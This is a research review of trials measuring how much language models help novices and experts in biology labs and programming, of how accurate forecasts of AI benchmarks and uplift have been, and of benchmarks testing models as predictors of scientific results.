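Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give a full account of Active Site's trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

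Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could not ask anyone for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Those in the model group could use all the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including two that came out during the trial. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

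Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus in the trial was a harmless one that cannot replicate by itself.) The main outcome was how many people completed all three. Converting Active Site's percentages into people gives:

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 | 59 |
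| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4** | **5** |

The reported success rates, 5.2% in the model group and 6.6% in the comparison group, reflect a difference of one person. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the comparison group's.

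### What nine successes can rule out

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the internet-only rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet-only rate was 6.6%, the true rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. Models might have greatly reduced novices' completion rate on the core tasks or more than doubled it.

The organisers had expected far more people to succeed. They chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 people. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (a rise in completion from 6.6% to 12.4%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

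The trial would usually have missed a small or medium effect, so its finding of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence against one. The result does make a very large effect unlikely. If models had tripled the completion rate to about 20%, about 15 people in the model group should have finished, but only four did.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect is positive. If 12% of novices complete a task without models, 17% would complete it with them, and plausibly anything from 9% to 31%.

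The pooled analysis was *post hoc*: the team had not planned it before the trial. Researchers who see a disappointing main result can usually think of several other analyses, and some will look better by chance. Alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which reduces this worry.

The same statistical model estimates that AI models make novices 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. This ratio can't be calculated by cubing 1.42, which would give 2.9.

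The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full trial (P = 0.059) but reached it among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an improvement, and cell culture was one of several tasks the team tested. A modest benefit still seems more likely than not.

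The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. If a few more people in one group complete the first step, that group will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One common explanation for the small effect is that the work requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to put into words. A novice can read an accurate description of healthy cells and still not recognise them under a microscope. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation.

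Participants may also have used the models badly. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose what went wrong. However, more use would not necessarily have helped, because people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The models also gave wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before doing any cloning by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of the 77 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

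But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people made their last attempt with the right materials and the right method. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of these 29 people, compared with 21% of the 56. So just over half of the 60 people who requested materials were following a plan that could not work, however skilled they were in the lab.

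The 41% is probably too high as an estimate of how the others would have done with a correct plan, because people who plan well may also do the hands-on work more carefully. The reanalysis covers only the model group, so it can't show whether people with only the internet planned any better.

Still, it changes what the trial implies about newer models, because better advice would make little difference if manual skill were the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but correct advice in a replayed conversation doesn't show that a novice would have followed it successfully.

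### Why both results can be right

The laboratory trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, but its size does not explain why it found no effect as large as the one on computer-based tests. An odds ratio of 4.16, as on those tests, would have raised the core completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%, or 17 people out of 77. Only four finished, and 23% lies outside the plausible range of 2% to 17%. Models must have helped less with the core laboratory tasks than with the test questions.

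(The two headline figures also use different units. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds and the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so the fair comparison is between roughly 3.6 and 1.4.)

The clearest reason is that the tasks differ. A written question supplies the relevant facts and often a list of possible answers, whereas participants in the laboratory had to work out what they needed to know, turn it into a question, and carry out the answer by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

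The outcomes were also scored differently. A test gives credit for each right answer, but the laboratory trial's main outcome gave none to someone who completed two core tasks and narrowly failed the third. Four people in the model group and five in the other group completed all three. Based on the success rates for each task, only one or two people in the model group and one in the other would have done so if success on each task had been independent of the others. The same few capable people tended to succeed at every task, although part of this overlap arose because participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production.

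People with only the internet also had more opportunity to catch up in the laboratory, where they had eight weeks to watch videos, read and retry as often as they liked. Someone with 90 minutes for an unfamiliar virology question has little chance of learning the subject. The Long-Form Virology result suggests something similar, since the advantage of having a model disappeared once everyone had the right paper.

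Differences between the participants are harder to interpret. Half of the laboratory participants studied a biological subject, so they may have needed less help with terminology than the ten people who answered the written tests. But some of those ten had experience testing language models, which undergraduates in the trial might have lacked. Nobody has given both kinds of task to the same people, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

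### What experts gain from models

There is some evidence on experts using models, mostly from written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 produced at most a small, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet alone. It also cites a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in quality between plans written with and without models.

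OpenAI's trial is unusual because it included both experts and students. Half of the participants had PhDs, and the rest were students who had taken some biology. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Experts may have gained more, whereas students would be expected to gain more if models mainly replaced training. But the gains are too small and uncertain to show which group benefits more.

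Later trials of experts found larger effects. In 2026, Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists on written planning tasks. Those with models earned an average of 64% of the marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. The trial had only 33 participants, and Anthropic sells the models it tested. The result can't be compared directly with the gains Zhang and colleagues found for novices, because the tasks and marking were different.

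Other laboratory trials have been very small. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. The results favoured AI but were not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on trials as rare, short or limited to about ten people.

Either novices or experts could gain more from using a model. A model can tell novices more that they don't already know. But Hong and colleagues argue that experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. That would help explain why some trained researchers have worked successfully with AI systems while novices struggled.

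Outside biology, some studies have found that AI helps weaker performers most, and others that it helps stronger performers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average, with the least skilled gaining most and the best gaining little. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave an AI adviser to small-business owners in Kenya. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse.

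One possible explanation is how much judgement the user needs. The support assistant suggested replies for the conversation in front of the agent, whereas the business owners had to decide which problems to raise and which advice to follow. Laboratory research looks more like running a business in this respect. If the explanation is right, models would widen the gap between experts and novices in research, even if they narrow it on written tests. (METR's trial of experienced programmers had no novices, so it can't test this.)

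### Repeating the trial with newer models

Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site plans to repeat its trial and suggests extending it to other groups, such as PhD students. That would help fill the largest gap in the evidence, especially if the PhD students were randomly assigned to work with or without models on the same tasks as the novices.

Trials take much longer than the time between model releases. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's co-authors, says that four people worked on the trial for more than a year and that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The post proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide.

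METR considers skilled staff, particularly for running operations, the main constraint on such trials, ahead of money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. Trials of experts are harder to run because experts are more difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

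## How accurate past forecasts have been

Enough forecasts about AI have now resolved that we can compare them with what happened. Forecasters have usually underestimated models' benchmark scores. In two trials, they considerably overestimated how much models would help people. Because these errors run in opposite directions, raising or lowering all forecasts about AI would not correct both.

### The 2022 tournament

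The XPT ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that later occurred:

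| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four such surprises are stronger evidence against the superforecasters' accuracy than one would be, since events with a 10% chance do happen. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. At the other extreme, if Olympiad gold had guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be the chance of gold alone, which was 2.3% for superforecasters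 and 8.6% for experts. The experts did better either way, giving the combined outcome a probability somewhere between 4 and 65 times as high as the superforecasters did.

The Olympiad forecast looks even more cautious a year later. Multiple AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, according to the forum post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Over all 38 questions, however, experts answering in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Climate technology is one area where superforecasters did better. The experts' median forecast of the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide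 from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect both their knowledge and a habit, common among specialists, of expecting fast progress in their own field.

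Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for both, but it would have failed on the AI benchmarks.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the top sixth. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. (Educated members of the public did far worse than either group of forecasters, scoring at about the level of the 3rd percentile of participants.)

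The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, but the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions over three years may be too few to reveal a link, or skill at near-term questions may not make someone better at long-term ones. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

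### A one-year survey of AI enthusiasts

Forecasters came much closer in a survey about 2025 by the AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI. Epoch AI compared the median answers of its 421 respondents with the results at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Best score, including OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
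| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for RE-Bench was nearly perfect, but this involved some luck because the result comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks. On this benchmark, 0 is the performance of the code that models start with and 1 is the human experts' baseline. The median forecast for FrontierMath was also almost exact. The median was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low for OSWorld, and 20 points too low for Cybench.

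Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because a model that wins hacking competitions would draw scrutiny. Others said the benchmark looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from its existing trend.

The way respondents were recruited may be one reason for the better results. The AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and the social network X, and they expected AI to advance very quickly. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 put the date at 2047, using the same definition.

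Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. If optimism explained the respondents' accuracy, the first group should have done better. The result counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because even the more cautious subscribers to an AI newsletter may have been more optimistic than the XPT's superforecasters.

The short horizon probably mattered more, because errors about growth rates compound over time. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and a forecaster thinks it doubles every seven. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and by a factor of 14 after three. The respondents also had some help from updated reference figures. Several weeks after launching the survey, the organisers added o3, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered with that figure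 in mind had already seen more than half of the rise from 2% to 40.7%.

Even one year ahead, respondents underestimated revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but this does not fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within the year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

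Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

Epoch AI concludes from the 30% forecast that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But the question depended on how OpenAI classified its own models. Under OpenAI's rules, the higher level meant that a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. Active Site's trial found no significant gain for novices using models from mid-2025, so a respondent who doubted that models would help beginners much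 may have been right about that and only misjudged how OpenAI would classify them.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's experts, whom the organisers picked for their professional standing, have been less accurate than the AI Digest's readers on at least one short-run question. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the experts forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

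The experts' forecast therefore looks about five years too slow, but the hard set had only 15 problems. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck rises with the number of models tested. The forecast was still probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to judge easily by how much.

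The panel's forecasts of task length had a similar problem. METR estimates an "80% time horizon" for each model, which is the length of software task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks of the survey opening, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected for the rest of the year.

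A further gain of 10% would exceed the experts' median. However, METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), so it can't show whether a later model has passed that mark. Superforecasters were less cautious than the experts this time. They expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

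#### Mathematics

In 2025, 23% of the experts LEAP surveyed predicted that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Traders in a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, were much more optimistic. In July 2025, their prices implied a 57% chance that a model would score at least 80% by the end of 2026.

The traders' view now looks closer to the truth. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This does not formally settle LEAP's question, which covered the whole benchmark before the corrections.

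The Millennium Prize Problems are a better test of research, but a claimed solution can take years to verify. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost identical median probabilities, 20.4% and 20.5%, that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, considers a problem solved only if the solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Mayland gave a 2% chance of a solution by 2027, largely because of the two-year rule, 40% by 2030, and 80% by 2040.

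AI has contributed to serious mathematics since LEAP asked its question. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts three results obtained with AI in 2026 on well-known lists of open problems: the Jacobian conjecture, one full problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, and half of another problem from Green's list. METR calls this count a crude measure, and none of the three is a Millennium problem.

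In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a large set of further manuscripts from the same model. OpenAI warns that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Even a flawless Millennium proof published at the end of 2026 could not meet the Clay Institute's conditions before the end of 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved so far, seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement. With the same delay, the announcement for a 2026 proof would come in 2033, so LEAP's 2030 question would resolve as "no". A forecaster might reasonably raise her estimate because of OpenAI's claim, but nobody can score the 2025 forecasts against it yet.

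#### Drugs

LEAP's drug question will take even longer to resolve. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts put the share at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Given how long trials take, most of the drugs that will determine the 2040 share have not yet been given to patients.

### Predictions of the laboratory trial

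A forecast of a trial concerns models that already exist, so it tests whether people can judge how useful a known model is. Before Active Site had results from its laboratory trial of novices, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. These are the median answers, with the ratio between them in the last column:

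| Forecasters | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups greatly overestimated how many novices with models would complete all three tasks. The virologists' forecast was especially unrealistic, because 40% of novices could complete all three only if at least 40% succeeded at molecular cloning, and only 12 of the 77 in the model group (16%) did.

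It is less clear that forecasters overrated the models. The virologists' largest relative error was overestimating the success rate of people *without* models by more than a factor of four. They expected models to multiply the completion rate by only 1.3, which is closer to the observed ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0. The trial's confidence interval for the ratio is also wide enough to include every forecast in the table.

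Measuring the gain in percentage points gives a different result. The superforecasters' median forecasts with and without AI differ by 8 points, the virologists' by 10 and the full sample's by 15. All three are above the rough 95% range for the true difference, which is −9 to +6 points. Forecasters therefore overestimated how many extra novices would finish because of the models, but much of that error came from overestimating how many could finish at all. The trial's co-author, writing for METR, says that novices' ability without AI had previously been a major point of disagreement.

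The superforecasters' lead over the experts is also uncertain. Virologists predicted 40% for the model group and everyone else 20%, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (P = 0.065). The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and all the experts was weaker (P = 0.24). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. Of the 15 most accurate people on the 12 questions that could be scored, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. These results favour the superforecasters, but they come from a single trial.

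Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. They now expected 7% of the model group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is surprisingly narrow, because in a group of 77 people chance alone could easily turn a true rate of 7% into a result of 4% or 10%. The forecasters, who had at first given too little weight to the difficulty of the work, may now be relying too much on one small trial.

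### Predictions of the developer trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied experts using AI at their own jobs in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

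Tasks took 19% *longer* when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the forecasts and the result come to:

| | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% | 37 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% | 46 |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% | 48 |
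| **Result** | **+19%** | **71** |

The economists and machine-learning experts had detailed information about the projects and the study's design. Their reward for accuracy was small, with a maximum of $50 for most of them, but carelessness would probably have scattered their answers rather than pushed the averages so far in one direction.

The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI on their work, even after weeks of experience.

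Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large and complicated, averaging more than a million lines of code. They also depended on unwritten conventions. The models were unreliable, so the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Overconfidence in AI may have led the programmers to use it when it did not help. Most of these reasons would apply less to a beginner or a new project, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to programming in general.

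The follow-up trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers now took 18% less time on tasks when using AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence, mainly because so many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI cut the time for half of a programmer's tasks by 10% and for the other half by 50%, and all the tasks were equally long, the true average saving would be 30%, but a trial without the second half would measure 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to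 say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the raw figures. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that recent models seem to speed programmers up materially but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The economists and machine-learning experts were clearly wrong about early 2025. Their forecast of almost 40% may have been roughly right for tools that came out a year or two later, though no trial has shown this.

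### Who predicts experiments well

Outside AI, experts have sometimes predicted the results of experiments very well. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked more than 200 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The academics' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

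An academic's citations, seniority and field had no clear relation to accuracy. As a group, the academics made smaller errors than students and other non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness.

Averaging could not correct the AI forecasts in the same way, because most of the people who predicted the result of METR's trial made the same error. The machine-learning experts' average forecast was still off by 57 percentage points.

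The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study also had the advantage of seeing the results for three basic incentives before forecasting the others. Active Site's forecasters had no such reference point. If they had known that 6.6% of novices would finish without models, and had kept the ratios implied by their median forecasts, the virologists would have predicted about 9% for the model group and the superforecasters about 13%, making the virologists more accurate. This calculation is only suggestive, because people don't always reason in ratios, but it shows how much the ranking of forecasters can depend on what the organisers tell them.

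### Underrated scores and overrated help

The surveys and trials above contain ten forecasts of AI test results that can be checked reasonably well. Seven were too low: the four XPT forecasts and those for Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro. The AI Digest survey's forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Only two trials measured how much AI helped people in practice, and forecasters overestimated the help in both.

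The seven misses in the same direction are far from independent, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The forecasts people hear about may also be a biased sample, because a trial that surprises the experts attracts more attention than one that goes as expected, and researchers rarely collect forecasts for trials at all.

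Revenue is the most obvious evidence against the pattern. It is closer to practical value than a test score is, and forecasters predicted about half of what customers paid. But METR's programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so customers may also overrate the help they pay for. Customers can also pay for easier work, such as drafting an email, which has little to do with cloning DNA or repairing a huge program. High revenue is evidence against the claim that AI is useless, but it doesn't show how much AI helps with research.

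The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts suggest that experts also overrate the practical effects of technologies other than AI. Both technologies had to work outside the laboratory, at scale and at a tolerable cost, and the experts' errors were probably more than twice as large as those of a simple no-change forecast. It is easy to overlook delays in building and paying for things when imagining a technology's future.

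Forecasters can underestimate models' scores and also overestimate how much models help, because these are separate questions. If a forecaster underestimates how capable the models of 2028 will be but overestimates how much a model of any given capability helps, her errors will partly cancel out when she forecasts how much the 2028 models will help scientists. Her forecast may be fairly accurate, but correcting only one of the errors would make it worse.

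### When expertise gives good judgement

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, offers one explanation of why some forecasters do better than others. Specialists who saw the world through one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, forecast less accurately than foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more. He also found that specialists did hardly better than well-informed newspaper readers, that undergraduates did clearly worse, and that simple statistical rules often beat them all. The XPT results are very similar, in that participants were much more accurate than the public, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and neither group beat trend extrapolation.

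The idea of hedgehogs and foxes fits some of the AI forecasts too. A machine-learning expert who thinks mainly about how capable models are might predict a large speedup for programmers and give too little weight to code review, project conventions and time spent correcting mistakes. But economists and machine-learning experts, who presumably start from different big ideas, made nearly the same forecasts of METR's trial. None of these studies reports measuring thinking style and comparing it with accuracy, which would be necessary to show that it caused the errors.

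Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust if the situation contains regular signs of what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

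The programmers in METR's study had finished thousands of tasks and seen how long each one took, so they had learned to predict which would be slow. But a programmer who completes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Years of work can therefore make her better at judging a task's difficulty without teaching her how AI affects the time it takes.

Virologists face the same obstacle. They may have taught many students to grow cells, but those students had supervisors, written instructions and colleagues nearby, whereas Active Site's novices had nobody to ask. A virologist's experience is probably a good guide to how quickly a supervised student learns, but it would make her too optimistic about someone working alone with the internet.

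Benchmark scores are much easier to learn from. New results arrive every few weeks and often follow a trend, so attentive forecasters soon discover their mistakes. This may help explain why the AI Digest's respondents did well over a single year, although few had long careers in AI. It explains LEAP's LiveCodeBench forecast less well, unless most of the panel's economists and policy specialists had never followed that benchmark.

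Kahneman and Klein were writing mainly about quick, intuitive judgements, whereas the superforecasters and experts in these surveys had time to look things up. Deliberate reasoning can make up for missing experience if someone finds a good comparison, such as the failure rate of beginners in an earlier laboratory course. Forecasters of AI trials have had few such comparisons. Even if researchers ran a trial every six months, as METR proposes for biology, a forecaster would see only ten results in five years, about as many as in a short set of seed questions.

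## Using AI models as forecasters of science

Human forecasts are slow and expensive to collect. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, whereas one from a start-up's AI system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A model can also answer thousands of questions about past results, so researchers can measure its accuracy much faster than an expert's.

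A model that forecasts alone takes the expert's place by looking for evidence and giving a probability. A model that assists a human forecaster replaces the organisers' background notes and some of the discussion with colleagues, but the person still chooses the probability. Organisers can also prompt a model to simulate a panel of experts, which replaces recruitment, private estimates, feedback and revision. Someone still has to write a question that can be resolved.

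### Choosing between two results

*Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether AI models can predict scientific findings. Each question in its benchmark, BrainBench, showed two versions of a recent paper's abstract. One was real, and the other had the same background and methods but altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average and neuroscientists 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

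Rather than asking the models which version was real, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each version's wording and counted the more probable version as the model's choice. In later work, they trained a very small model on neuroscience papers, and it did about as well as the experts. Much of what BrainBench measures may therefore be familiarity with the patterns of one literature. That familiarity can still be useful, but a neuroscientist planning an experiment doesn't have two results to choose between with a guarantee that one is correct.

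### Predicting what an experiment will show

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after 31 March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, then asks for the outcome. About 40% are multiple choice. The rest require a written answer or a number within a range that specialists consider acceptable.

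Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. Human experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, scored about 20% on questions in their own subfields. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, and got everything else wrong would score 10–13%, so the weakest model did hardly better than guessing.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

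Knowing which predictions to trust matters more to a laboratory than a few points of average accuracy. If experts are right 80% of the time when they give an outcome the highest predictability rating, the laboratory might skip some of those experiments. It could not skip any based on a model that is right 20% of the time with no indication of when. Even the experts would not save the laboratory many experiments. Their accuracy is 20% overall and at least 5% at every rating, so they can have given the highest rating to no more than about a fifth of the questions.

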